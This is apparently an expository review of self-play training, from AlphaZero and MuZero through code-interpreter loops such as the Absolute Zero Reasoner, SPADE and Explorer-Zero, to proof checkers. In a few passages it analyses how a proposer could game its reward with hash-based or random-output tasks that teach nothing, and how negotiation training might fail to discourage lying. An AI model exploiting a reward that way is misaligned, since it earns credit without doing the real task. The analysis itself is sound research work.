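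The results stay informative because the opponent improves too. Two equal players each win about half their games, so each result carries close to one bit of information, the maximum for a win-or-loss outcome. To save computation, however, the program resigns games that it judges clearly lost, so those results come from its own estimate rather than from the rules. It plays 10% of games to the end and uses them to keep the share of resigned games that it could have won below 5%.

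*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied nearly the same loop to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in a program called AlphaZero. AlphaZero allows for draws and runs 800 simulations per move. It updates a single network continually, whereas AlphaGo Zero let a new network generate games only after it had won more than 55% of a 400-game match against the previous best. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero lost no games to the champion chess program Stockfish and eight to the champion shogi program Elmo.

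### What the developers supplied

Both papers list the knowledge of the games that went into the programs. Together with the general machinery, the inventory is as follows:

- *Legal moves and their effects.* The search has a perfect simulator, which lists the legal moves in every position and computes what the board looks like after each one.
- *Scoring.* Human scoring rules for Go are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their borders. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained under Tromp–Taylor rules, which a program can apply to any final position, although its test matches used Chinese rules.
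- *Game length.* Go games stop after 722 moves at the latest. AlphaZero declares a draw in chess and shogi games that run too long.
- *Board and move encoding.* The Go network receives 17 grids, which mark each player's stones over the last eight positions and whose turn it is. AlphaZero's chess input also tracks castling rights, repeated positions and moves without progress, and its output has a slot for each of 4,672 conceivable moves.
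- *Symmetries.* A Go position keeps its value when someone rotates or reflects the board. AlphaGo Zero uses this fact to turn each training position into eight, and also rotates or reflects positions at random during search.
- *Search.* Programmers wrote the tree search, and an automatic procedure tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings using a network from a preliminary run. AlphaZero scales its exploration noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game.
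- *Convolution.* The network applies the same small filters at every point on the board, so a pattern that it learns in one corner is available in the others.

Some of these items mattered less than others. AlphaZero beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 without using the symmetries, a result that *Learning to Play* (2026) also highlights. The symmetries are therefore not essential, but the match does not show how much they helped, because AlphaZero had also played more training games, 21 million to AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million. When Silver and colleagues replaced the move encoding with a plain list of moves for chess and shogi, training was slightly slower but the final strength was almost identical.

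The design of the network mattered far more. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same fixed set of self-play games. Replacing the older convolutional design with a residual one, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, raised playing strength by over 600 Elo points. Using one network instead of two to predict moves and winners added about another 600. Since the games were the same, these gains came from the developers' choices about network design.

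### Marcus's objection to "tabula rasa"

The AlphaGo Zero paper describes the program as starting *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed this. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes cognition as a function of four things:

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate representations, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. A true blank slate would have no *r* or *k*, and only a minimal *a*, such as a rule for adjusting weights in response to reward. Marcus points out that programmers built in the tree search, the convolutional layers, the board structure, the rules and the handling of symmetries. He adds that most of the team knew Go well, that one author was a European champion, and that the design drew on years of earlier computer Go research.

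Everyone accepts the inventory, most of which comes from DeepMind's own papers, but they disagree about which items count. Silver and colleagues define domain knowledge as whatever would have to change for the program to learn a different game of the same type. That definition excludes tree search and convolution, which carry over to chess, but includes the grid and the symmetries, although these follow from the rules of Go. Marcus counts everything the program didn't learn from experience, however general.

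Marcus's literal definition of a blank slate is of little use because every program would fail it. He cites mathematical results showing that no learner can do without some built-in algorithm and representation. His comparison with an earlier DeepMind system for Atari video games is more useful. That system had no rules, no tree search and no input tailored to a particular game beyond the screen, the score and the available controls. Marcus suspects that it would have failed at Go, and infers that AlphaGo Zero owes part of its strength to the extra structure. He had no experiment to support this, but the comparison of network designs also suggests it.

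DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero learned without human input holds up better if it refers to human examples, because the program did not need human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe a long-standing ambition to reach superhuman performance "with no human input", which is too broad for a program that was given the rules and win condition. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human players' moves. It predicted 54.3% of professional moves correctly, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network, but the self-taught player beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

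### What MuZero learned and what it still received

Marcus expected that DeepMind would not reach the same level of play if it removed more of the built-in knowledge. He also noted that its board-game programs could not learn the rules of a game. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, tested both points. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, kept the tree search but removed the simulator from it. MuZero's network turns the current position into an internal state and predicts how an imagined move would change that state. The internal state only has to help predict the moves the search will favour, the value of the position and, in Atari, the points scored, so it does not have to resemble a board.

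| | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a move inside the search | The simulator computes the new position | The network predicts a new internal state |
| Legal moves | The simulator lists them at every position in the search | The environment lists them for the current position only |
| End of the game inside the search | The simulator stops the search and supplies the result | The network predicts a value, and the search may run past the end |
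| Effect of a move actually played | The simulator supplies the new board | The environment supplies the new board |
| Result of a finished game | The rules determine it | The environment supplies it |

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. In Go, its learned model worked as well as AlphaZero's perfect simulator in searches of up to 10 seconds per move, although it had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. Marcus was therefore wrong about needing the rules, at least for search.

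A program that implemented the game rules ran every MuZero training game. It supplied the real board after each move, prevented illegal moves and reported the winner. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that MuZero plays without any knowledge of the rules, but this is true only of its search. MuZero learned which moves are legal because illegal ones never occurred in its games. AlphaZero relies on the rules hundreds of times for each move it plays, while MuZero relies on them only when it makes the move. In Marcus's terms, part of the innate knowledge (*k*) became part of the experience (*e*). But if "external" means outside the learner, the rules are external in both programs.

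MuZero's encoding also retained its developers' knowledge of the games. It represents a chess move as a starting square, a target square and any promotion. Its input covers the last 100 chess positions instead of the usual eight so that it can predict draws correctly, a choice that required knowing the drawing rules. The developers also kept tree search and convolution.

MuZero's search helped even in Atari games, where Marcus had thought it would be of little use. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's method with a standard one that uses no search, the system learned Ms. Pacman more slowly and ended with a much lower score. This contradicts Marcus's claim about Atari but supports his broader view that built-in algorithms matter.

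MuZero's Atari scores also show that even exact scoring rules provide no signal to a learner that never scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to do many things right before scoring any points, and MuZero averaged 0, against 4,753 for a human tester.

### Counting the bits

The number of games reported in the papers limits how much information the results could have carried. A Go game has two possible results, so each result carries at most one bit. Chess and shogi also allow draws, which raises the limit to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, per game.

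| Training run | Games | Most that the results can carry |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 4.9 million | 0.6 megabytes |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 29 million | 3.6 megabytes |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 2.6 megabytes |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 4.8 megabytes |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 8.7 megabytes |

Based on the layer sizes in the paper, the network in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run has about 22.8 million weights. At 32 bits each, they take up about 91 megabytes, roughly 150 times the most information that all the run's game results could contain.

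Even the 0.6 megabytes is too generous for an observer who has the moves and the rules. The final position determines the score, so the result of a game played to the end adds zero bits. The search frequencies add nothing either, since they follow from the network, the rules and the random numbers that the search used. The Kolmogorov bound on a whole loop gives a similar result here. If θ_T stands for the weights after T updates and c for a small constant, then

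$$K(\theta_T) \le K(\text{rules}) + K(\text{training program}) + K(\text{seed}) + K(T) + c$$

If a computer could repeat the training run step by step, the rules, the program, the seed and the number of updates would describe all 91 megabytes of AlphaGo Zero's weights exactly. The number of updates, 700,000, takes only 20 bits to write down, and the rest might come to 100 kilobytes, a figure chosen only for illustration. But AlphaGo Zero's self-play, training and evaluation ran in parallel on many machines, so small differences in timing also affected the weights, and an exact description would have to record them.

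Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero to show that it is hard to tell where the information in a model's weights comes from. File size doesn't measure that information, because the network took up 91 megabytes even before training, when its weights were random and encoded nothing about Go. Training replaced some of that noise with structure that the rules already implied. The loop added the computation needed to extract that structure. AlphaZero's Go run used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips for 34 hours to generate games, or 170,000 chip-hours.

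Game results can give MuZero more information than they give AlphaZero, because MuZero's network starts without the rules. Early in training it cannot tell from the final position who has won, so it can learn something about scoring from being told the winner. But the scoring rules are short, so the network can learn only a limited amount this way, and once it has learned them, further results add no information about them.

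The win condition contributes very little information, but it determines what all those chip-hours train the player to do. Flipping the sign of z, like reversing a checker, would barely lengthen the program but would train a player that tries to lose. Marcus mentions playing to lose as a goal that might require retraining the system from scratch.

### Language models that learn from games

A language model can take the place of AlphaZero's network if software describes each position in words, reads the move from the model's reply and applies the rules. In SPIRAL, a training method from 2025, a model plays two-player games such as simplified poker against itself in this way and learns from who wins. SPIRAL reports that the model then also did better on mathematics tests, although none of the games contained such problems.

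The rules of poker specify the cards, bets and payoffs. Neither the rules nor the results of any number of games contain algebra, so whatever mathematics the model used in those tests must have come from pretraining. The games could still have made that mathematics easier to use, for example by rewarding the model for working through cases or weighing probabilities. AlphaZero, by contrast, had no pretraining. Its developers trained a separate network for each game, and Marcus found no evidence that what it learned in one game helped in another.

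Higher test scores also do not prove that the win condition caused the improvement, since practice at producing long answers in a fixed format could help a base model by itself. A run on the same games with randomly chosen winners would separate the two effects by removing only the link between good play and reward.

Games with fixed rules are also a narrow class. Silver and colleagues say AlphaGo Zero's method applies most directly to two-player zero-sum games without hidden information. MuZero does not directly address poker. Marcus argued that other kinds of task, such as understanding language or forming coalitions, would need their own built-in machinery.

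Chojecki attributes the difference between Go and open-ended tasks to the verifier. The rules of Go determine the result of a finished game without any noise, and open-ended tasks have nothing equivalent. He derives that a loop improves in expectation if the verifier's scores track real performance closely enough to outweigh the noise in both generating and judging answers. He argues that when a model judges its own work, the judging is about as noisy as the generating, and improvement typically does not last. His condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that fails it may still improve. His advice to strengthen the verifier instead of the generator is still reasonable, but his claim that the condition explains "exactly why" practitioners' training stalls is too strong.

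The rules of Go fully define what counts as winning, but rules can cover only part of an open-ended task. For an explanation of photosynthesis, they can limit the length, require certain terms and forbid others. Checking those rules doesn't establish whether the explanation is true or whether a 12-year-old would understand it. In a negotiation game, the rules can award points for the final deal, but training on those points doesn't discourage lying unless lying lowers the score.

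Developers can fill the gap by adding to the win condition, but the rules then bring in more than a small amount of external signal. A word game that accepts only real words needs a dictionary. SPIN, which Chojecki lists among the zero-sum language games, trains a model to favour human-written answers over those of its own previous version. The model supplies its own opponent, as AlphaZero does, but SPIN's win condition depends on a collection of human answers.

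## Code interpreters and simulators

A programming language determines what every program does, as the rules of Go determine the result of every legal move. It also provides endless new problems, because a model can be asked to predict what any new program will do. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a self-training loop on these properties in *Absolute Zero*. Pu and colleagues based their loop on this system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner. In their version, a model predicts the output of programs that it wrote itself. The Absolute Zero Reasoner also has two other types of task, and Zhao and colleagues describe the method as learning with "zero data".

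### How the Absolute Zero Reasoner works

Each task starts as a triplet (p, i, o), in which the program p turns the input i into the output o. Suppose p adds up a list of numbers and doubles the total, and i is the list [1, 2, 3]. Then o is 12. The loop hides part of the triplet, and the solver has to supply it:

- *Deduction.* The solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output. Python compares values rather than text, so two ways of writing the same fraction both count as right.
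- *Abduction.* The solver sees the program and the output and looks for an input. Python runs the program on the solver's input and accepts anything that gives the right output, so [6] is as good an answer as [1, 2, 3].
- *Induction.* The solver sees a short description of the program and half of a set of input–output pairs, and writes a program of its own. Python tests it on the pairs that the solver has not seen.

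The proposer never has to supply an answer, so it can set questions that it cannot answer itself. For deduction and abduction, it looks at six earlier triplets and writes a new program and input, and Python computes the output. For induction, it takes a program from the pool and writes new inputs and a description, and Python computes the outputs. In R-Zero, by contrast, the answer key is a vote among the solver's answers.

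Python also decides which tasks enter the pool. Besides running without an error and giving the same output twice, a program must avoid a list of banned modules. The solver's success rate on a task, r̄, then determines the proposer's reward. The loop estimates it from eight attempts:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

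The proposer gets its maximum reward, 0.875, for a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts. Zhao and colleagues argue that tasks on which the solver occasionally succeeds give the richest feedback. But by the verdict bound, a verdict carries at most 0.54 bits at a success rate of one in eight, and at most one bit at one in two. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to tasks that are harder than those whose verdicts can carry the most information.

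### What the "zero data" label leaves in place

By "zero data", Zhao and colleagues mean that nobody gives the model any tasks or answers. They say openly that the model learns with the help of an environment. With the boundary around the model alone, a good deal still comes from outside:

- *The interpreter* computes the recorded outputs and produces the verdicts.
- *A seed triplet* starts the process. Its program is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.
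- *A list of 15 banned modules and functions* covers random numbers, dates and times, hashing, and access to the operating system.
- *The determinism check* runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ.
- *Written prompts* describe each type of task, repeat the list of banned modules and ask for tasks unlike the examples shown.
- *The pretrained weights* come from Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1, models that could already read and write Python.

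The seed contributes almost nothing, and Zhao and colleagues note that the base model could have started without it. The list of banned modules is intended for safety, but it also makes some useless tasks harder to write. For example, a program could hash its input, scrambling it into an unpredictable number, and return whether that number is even. The program is deterministic, so it would pass the two-run check, but the solver could only guess. It would be right about half the time, and the proposer would earn about 0.5 for a task that teaches nothing. Banning the hashing modules removes the easiest way to write such a task, though a few lines of ordinary arithmetic can also scramble a number.

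The determinism check runs each program twice, so it can miss nondeterministic programs. If a program's output depends on a fair coin flip, the two runs differ only half the time, and a program that gives a different output once in a hundred runs passes 98% of the time. Without the ban on random numbers, many more unreliable answer keys would pass.

### Scores before and after training

Zhao and colleagues tested the models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, none of which supplied training tasks. The overall score is the mean of the coding and mathematics averages. Some of the gains printed in the paper do not match its scores. For example, one chart lists gains of 10.5 and 13.5 points for the two larger Coder models, but the scores beside them differ by 10.2 and 13.2. The gains below are differences between overall scores, and the averages for Qwen2.5-14B are calculated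 from its individual benchmark results.

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.5 → 58.2 | 28.7 → 41.9 | 42.1 → 50.1 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 10.2 |
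| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | 13.2 |

Every run used the same interpreter, checks and training settings, yet the gains range from 3.2 to 13.2 points, so the interpreter alone cannot explain the size of a gain. Mathematics scores also rose more than coding scores in every case, although neither Python nor the loop's tasks included competition mathematics. Some of the individual changes reflect only a few problems. On the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's score rose from 6.7 to 20.0, or from two correct answers to six.

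In the Absolute Zero Reasoner results, whether self-made tasks beat human-curated ones depends on the starting model. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their best 7-billion-parameter model beat models trained on human-curated problems. It started from the Coder model and scored 50.4, while the better of two versions of the Coder model trained on 22,000 coding problems scored 44.3. The next best model overall, Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained on 57,000 human-curated problems and scored 1.8 points below the Absolute Zero Reasoner. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B, and the Absolute Zero Reasoner reached only 46.8 from there. On Llama-3.1-8B, training on curated mathematics problems also did better, by 20.5 to 19.2.

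The ablations, which remove one component at a time, all used Qwen2.5-7B. With deduction tasks alone, the model achieved about half of the full 7.0-point gain, scoring 43.3. With a proposer that wrote tasks but received no training of its own, it scored 45.4, so training the proposer accounted for 1.4 of the 7.0 points. None of the ablations replaced the interpreter.

### What running a program adds

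A program and its input determine the output, so running the program adds no facts beyond the conventions of the language. For example, Python rounds 54.5 to 54 because it rounds halves to the nearest even number, and it evaluates −7 // 2 as −4 because whole-number division rounds down. These conventions can be surprising, but Python's documentation explains both, and a pretrained model has very likely read it.

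The model cannot reliably apply such rules through many steps. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, asked Qwen3-4B-Base to write short programs and state what each would print. The model's answer differed from Python's output on more than 40% of ordinary programs, and on more than 60% of those that involved one of two known misunderstandings of the language. *CodeReasoner* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning alone gave limited and unstable gains on such tasks, and attributes this to the model's lack of knowledge about how code executes.

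Training can teach a model to do some of an interpreter's computation itself. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), a model first learns from step-by-step descriptions of programs running. It then predicts what programs will print, and receives a reward of +1 if running the program confirms the prediction and −1 if not. This training is meant to let the model simulate its own solutions to programming problems. As its predictions improve, the model learns less from the interpreter's results, although the interpreter remains equally external.

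### Replacing execution with the model's own prediction

Chauhan and colleagues also tested what happens when the answer key comes from the model instead of Python. Their loop resembles the deduction part of the Absolute Zero Reasoner. Qwen3-4B-Base writes programs, states their outputs and tries to predict each output eight times. The loop discards tasks that the model gets right in all eight attempts or in none, and trains the model on correct solutions to the rest. They ran each version of the loop twice, for three rounds each time.

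They tracked two errors that the base model often made. One was rounding halves away from zero, so 54.5 became 55. The other was assuming that Python rounds towards zero in whole-number division and remainders, which gives −3 for −7 // 2. The table shows how often the models made each error on test questions designed to expose it.

| Source of the answer key | Rounding error, run 1 / run 2 | Division error, run 1 / run 2 |
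|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61% / 62% | 41% / 42% |
| Python runs the program | 4% / 4% | 10% / 6% |
| The model states the output, and Python must agree | 16% / 19% | 5% / 17% |
| The model states the output, with no check | 67% / 42% | 36% / 23% |
| Python runs the program, but no task involves either error | 37% / 56% | 33% / 39% |

Execution nearly eliminated the rounding error in both runs. Without execution, the error became slightly more common in one run and less common in the other. An unchecked answer key still carries some information, because the model sometimes states the right output. In the first round of one run, 22 of 60 stated outputs involving the rounding rule were right, 14 contained the usual error and 24 were wrong in some other way. Training on such a key can help or harm, depending on chance.

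The last row of the table suggests that the verdicts don't explain all of the improvement. In one run, rounding errors fell from 61% to 37% although no training task exposed them. The versions also differed in how much they trained. In the first round of one run, the plain execution key left 1,769 training examples, while the key that required agreement left 763. Still, execution did far better than the last row on both errors in both runs, so relevant verdicts clearly mattered for this small model.

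Training with Python's verdicts also made the models sometimes overcorrect. The remainder of −90 divided by 9 is 0, and the base model usually got such questions right, giving the divisor (here 9) in 10% of its answers. After training, the models gave the divisor in about a third of theirs. Python would reject that answer, but it can only check the tasks it is given. Every task that corrected the division error had a non-zero remainder, so a model could pass all of them by learning to add the divisor whenever the signs differ. The lack of zero-remainder tasks cannot be the only cause, because one run of the version without relevant tasks showed a weaker form of the same error.

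### Correct execution of the wrong program

Running a program in an interpreter shows what the program does, but not whether it does what someone intended. Chauhan and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a model to misread "at most n" as "less than n". The model then wrote one-sentence specifications and programs to implement them. Running the programs in Python produced the answer key, and the solver saw only the specification and the input.

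Suppose a task is to count the prices that are at most 7 in the list [4, 7, 7, 9]. The right answer is 3, but a model that misreads "at most" as "below" writes a program that counts prices below 7, and Python correctly returns 1. A solver that answers 3 then fails. Chauhan and colleagues checked 1,302 such tasks, and the answer key contained the misreading in every one. After three rounds, accuracy on questions that exposed the misreading was between 0% and 3% in all four runs.

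In a second version, the model from before the fine-tuning wrote the programs for the answer key, and the share of right answers rose to between 23% and 58%. Python executed the programs in both versions, so execution cannot explain the difference. The useful signal came from the earlier model, which did not have the error and acted as a teacher. Chauhan and colleagues call the result an upper limit because developers do not usually know in advance which model is free of a particular error.

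Even that teacher could not correct a flawed question. When the topic list asked for tasks in which the limit was missing from the list of prices, the fine-tuned model kept the limit in the list in all 2,061 checkable tasks. It often changed the specification instead, for instance by adding that the limit did not count. Any program that follows such a specification gives the same answer as the misreading.

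Deduction and abduction in the Absolute Zero Reasoner avoid this problem because the solver sees the program itself. Induction is more exposed because the proposer writes the description that accompanies the examples, and Zhao and colleagues place no constraints on its content. If the description misstates the program, Python still scores the solver against the program, though the example pairs give the solver some chance of detecting the conflict.

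### An interpreter without a pretrained model

All of these loops start from models already trained on human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with two randomly initialised networks, a generator and a learner, connected through an interpreter for a minimal programming language. The generator writes programs from eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts, the interpreter runs them, and the learner learns to predict each next byte of their output. Every string of instructions runs, so the generator doesn't have to learn any grammar first.

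Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for output that the learner found hard to predict. But a program can be hard to predict just because it mixes in random bytes, much as a hashing program could exploit the reward in the Absolute Zero Reasoner. They instead reward a program if learning from its output would change the learner's weights along the same line as their movement since about the midpoint of the run so far. Output that the learner has mastered hardly changes the weights, and noise changes them in unrelated directions.

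Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on text, images, speech and melodies that it had not been trained on. Its prediction error fell as a power law of the computation used for self-play. Programs drawn at random from the same language led to much slower improvement. The generator found a program for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, while a sample of 164 million random programs contained none. The interpreter was the same in both cases, so the faster progress came from choosing better programs to run.

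Their explanation separates universal structure, such as copying and repetition, from contingent information about a particular world. Their formula for the prediction loss amounts to

$$L = E + a\,N^{-\alpha} + b\,D_c^{-\beta} + c\,D_u^{-\gamma}$$

where N is the size of the model, D_c the amount of contingent information available to it and D_u the amount of universal structure. The other letters are constants. Self-play can increase D_u, which shrinks the last term. It cannot change D_c, so the third term stays fixed and the loss levels off higher than it would with natural data. Cowsik and colleagues conclude that facts about a particular world must enter through interaction with that world.

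The formula is an interpretation of the results, since Cowsik and colleagues did not measure D_c or D_u directly. They did estimate epiplexity by training new learners on programs from successive stages of the generator, and found that it rose steadily. They also made a small use of natural data, choosing settings such as the learning rate based on prediction losses on web text and DNA. Their models had fewer than 25 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of Qwen2.5-7B, so it is not yet clear whether the pattern holds for larger models.

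### Simulators and the facts they contain

A simulator can supply some of the contingent information that an interpreter lacks. For example, a physics engine needs a value for the strength of gravity to predict how an object falls. Someone had to measure that value, which can't be computed from the rules of Python.

A simulator also contains its authors' simplifications. A table-tennis ball takes nearly 3 seconds to fall 20 metres in air, but 2.0 seconds in a simulator that leaves out air resistance. A solver trained on that simulator would lose reward for the true answer and learn the false one. The Python interpreter can't misrepresent its subject in this way because, apart from bugs, what it does is what the language means.

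ScienceWorld, a text-based simulator of school science experiments, includes simplified models of heat and electrical circuits. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, used it for self-play, along with two other environments that people had built. ALFWorld presents household tasks in text, and AppWorld simulates everyday apps filled with the data of invented users. In each, the loop works as follows:

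1. The proposer explores the environment from some initial state and declares a task.
2. It carries out the task itself and marks subtasks as it completes them. The software saves the state of the environment at each mark and at the end.
3. The solver starts from the same initial state and receives only the final task description.
4. A program compares the changes that the solver made with the saved ones. If the final states match, the solver earns 1. Otherwise it earns the share of subtask states that it reached along the way.
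5. The proposer earns most when half of the solver's attempts succeed, with additions for subtasks and for varied actions.

In the Absolute Zero Reasoner, the proposer can write a program in one go and have Python run and check it. In an app full of data, a proposer may not know from the first screen which tasks are possible. Carrying out a task shows that it is achievable, and the simulator provides the final state used to judge the solver's work.

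Partial credit gives the solver more to learn from than a right-or-wrong verdict. When all attempts in a group at one task earn the same reward, the solver learns nothing from them, as in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all G attempts earn the same binary reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. This is about 66% for eight attempts at a task that the solver completes one time in twenty. If all eight attempts fail, a binary reward gives no signal, but the attempts may differ in how many subtasks they complete. If each failed attempt completes none, one or two subtasks with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the chance that all eight get the same partial credit is 0.5⁸ + 0.3⁸ + 0.2⁸, or about 0.4%.

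Liu and colleagues compared Explorer-Zero with Self-Challenging, the strongest of the other self-play methods they tested. With 4-billion-parameter models, Explorer-Zero scored 18.67 points higher on ALFWorld and 7.23 points higher on ScienceWorld. On AppWorld, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with Explorer-Zero completed 59.67% of tasks, compared with 51.93% for Self-Challenging and 62.65% for reinforcement learning on human-written tasks. In all three environments, later training on human-written tasks also produced better results when it started from the self-play model.

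Explorer-Zero therefore recovered most of what human-written tasks could provide on AppWorld, but in a world that people had filled with apps, users and data. Since the tests took place in the same environments, the scores do not separate general skill from familiarity with a particular simulator. The simulator also cannot check that a task description matches the saved state. If the proposer described its task as making a playlist of the three most-played songs but picked the wrong three, a solver that picked the right ones would fail. The loop's filter would not catch this mistake, because it checks that every app or object named in the description appeared in the proposer's actions.

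### Environments that the model writes

In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026), the model also writes the environment. It first acts as a designer, producing a small interactive world in Python with one function that starts an episode and another that returns an observation and a reward for each action. The same model then acts as an agent that tries to succeed in that world.

The designer also writes a hint for each environment, and the agent plays 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. 40% of the designer's reward depends on how much the hint raises the agent's average result. The designer earns nothing for this part if the environment is hopeless even with the hint or if the agent has already mastered it. The other 60% depends on how often the agent wins, and the designer earns the full amount for win rates between 40% and 60%.

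Such an environment can contain only what its designer puts into it. Some of SPADE's games involve physics but don't use a physics engine, so if the designer writes a wrong formula, the game rewards the agent for agreeing with it. SPADE's check that each game is valid Python and runs would not catch the error. The agent can still learn something from the environment, because running the code produces consequences of the rules that the model might not have foreseen when it wrote them.

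SPADE does not rely on the model alone, because each game design starts from a passage in a collection of 10,000 mathematics and 5,000 science documents. The designer can also draw on a memory of earlier environments. Liu and colleagues trained several versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and averaged each version's scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and puzzles.

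| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 50.2 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| Without documents | 53.5 |
| Without the memory | 53.2 |
| Without designer training or the memory | 40.5 |
| Fixed environments by GPT-5.5, based on documents | 53.0 |

Liu and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of each trained version using these same benchmarks, so the scores are somewhat inflated. Even so, the version without documents suggests that a model can learn from environments it wrote itself, though that version peaked early and could later fall below the untrained model. Its environments scored 0.04 on a measure of variety, compared with 0.68 for full SPADE. At one point it produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row, and Python ran each one correctly.

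The documents could have supplied facts as well as variety. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, full SPADE raised the score from 70.4 to 75.8, while the version without documents reached 71.8. But the version with documents and no memory reached only 72.3, so the benchmark does not show that the agent learned science from the passages. More than four-fifths of the total gain came from four sets of logic, mathematics and algorithm puzzles, the tests that most resemble the training games. Competition mathematics improved by about one point.

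SPADE also scored 58.3, against 53.0 for a model trained on RLVE, a collection of 400 human-engineered environments. This comparison favours environments that change with the learner over a hand-built collection, at least on these tests. It does not test a model isolated from human input, because SPADE's designer read human documents throughout.

In a second set of experiments, the designer wrote simulated software tools, databases and user requests, this time with 15,000 documents about code. The 30-billion-parameter model improved on three tool-use benchmarks: from 62.0 to 75.9 on ACEBench-Agent, from 49.0 to 54.7 on the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, and from 49.0 to 52.6 on τ²-bench. Liu and colleagues observe that the gains were largest where the benchmark most resembled the generated environments. Part of that resemblance came from the developers, who prompted the designer for the same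 family of tasks that the benchmarks use, although it saw no test questions.

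## Proof checkers and theorem statements

Running a program in a Python interpreter shows what the program does on one input. *Propose, Solve, Verify* gives the example of a model that has to write a program to recognise prime numbers, where the only test is whether the program returns "true" for 3. A program that returns "true" for 3 and "false" for everything else would pass, despite being wrong about every other prime. More tests would catch this program, but no finite set of tests covers every whole number. A proof can cover all of them, and a proof checker is a program that decides whether a proof is valid.

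### How a proof checker reaches a verdict

Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, define arithmetic with a handful of axioms. Three of them are enough to show how a checker works. In these axioms, s(n) stands for the number after n:

1. n + 0 = n.
2. n + s(m) = s(n + m).
3. If a statement holds for 0, and holds for s(n) whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every n.

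Suppose a model has to prove that 0 + n = n. Axiom 1 states that n + 0 = n, but no axiom states that the order of addition doesn't matter, so the proof needs axiom 3, induction. For n = 0, the claim is 0 + 0 = 0, an instance of axiom 1. Now assume that 0 + n = n for some n. Then 0 + s(n) = s(0 + n) by axiom 2, and s(0 + n) = s(n) by the assumption. By axiom 3, the claim holds for every n.

The checker compares each step with the rule that the step cites. If the model had cited axiom 1 for the whole theorem, the checker would have rejected the proof because the symbols don't match. The checker doesn't use the probability that the model gave to its proof, so it rejects an invalid step even if the model was 99% sure of it and accepts a valid proof even if the model produced it by luck.

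*Propose, Solve, Verify* defines the guarantee. For a problem x, let Y be the set of correct answers and Z the set of answers that the checker accepts. The checker is *sound* if Z ⊆ Y, meaning it accepts only correct answers, and *complete* if Y ⊆ Z, meaning it accepts every correct answer. The one-test check for prime numbers is unsound. Verus, which checks proofs about Rust programs, is sound as long as its trusted code has no bugs. It is not complete, and no general method for analysing programs can be both sound and complete.

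A proof checker's rejection is weaker evidence than its acceptance. Verus may reject a correct program until its author adds more proof hints, so the loop in *Propose, Solve, Verify* trains only on accepted solutions and does not penalise rejected ones. In mathematics, a failed proof leaves open whether the statement is true. To show that it is false, a prover has to prove its negation.

### Axioms, libraries and statements

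Descriptions of such loops often treat "the rules of mathematics" as a single input, but developers can supply three things separately:

- *The axioms and the checker* determine which proofs are valid.
- *A library of earlier results* lets a prover cite a known theorem in one step instead of proving it again. Poesia and colleagues note that proofs without such lemmas can be exponentially longer. The theorems in a library follow from the axioms, so what they save a prover is computation. A library also contains definitions, which someone had to choose.
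- *The statements to prove* determine what the system practises on. The axioms imply infinitely many theorems, including 0 = 0 and 1 = 1, and a list of statements picks out the ones that somebody considered worth proving.

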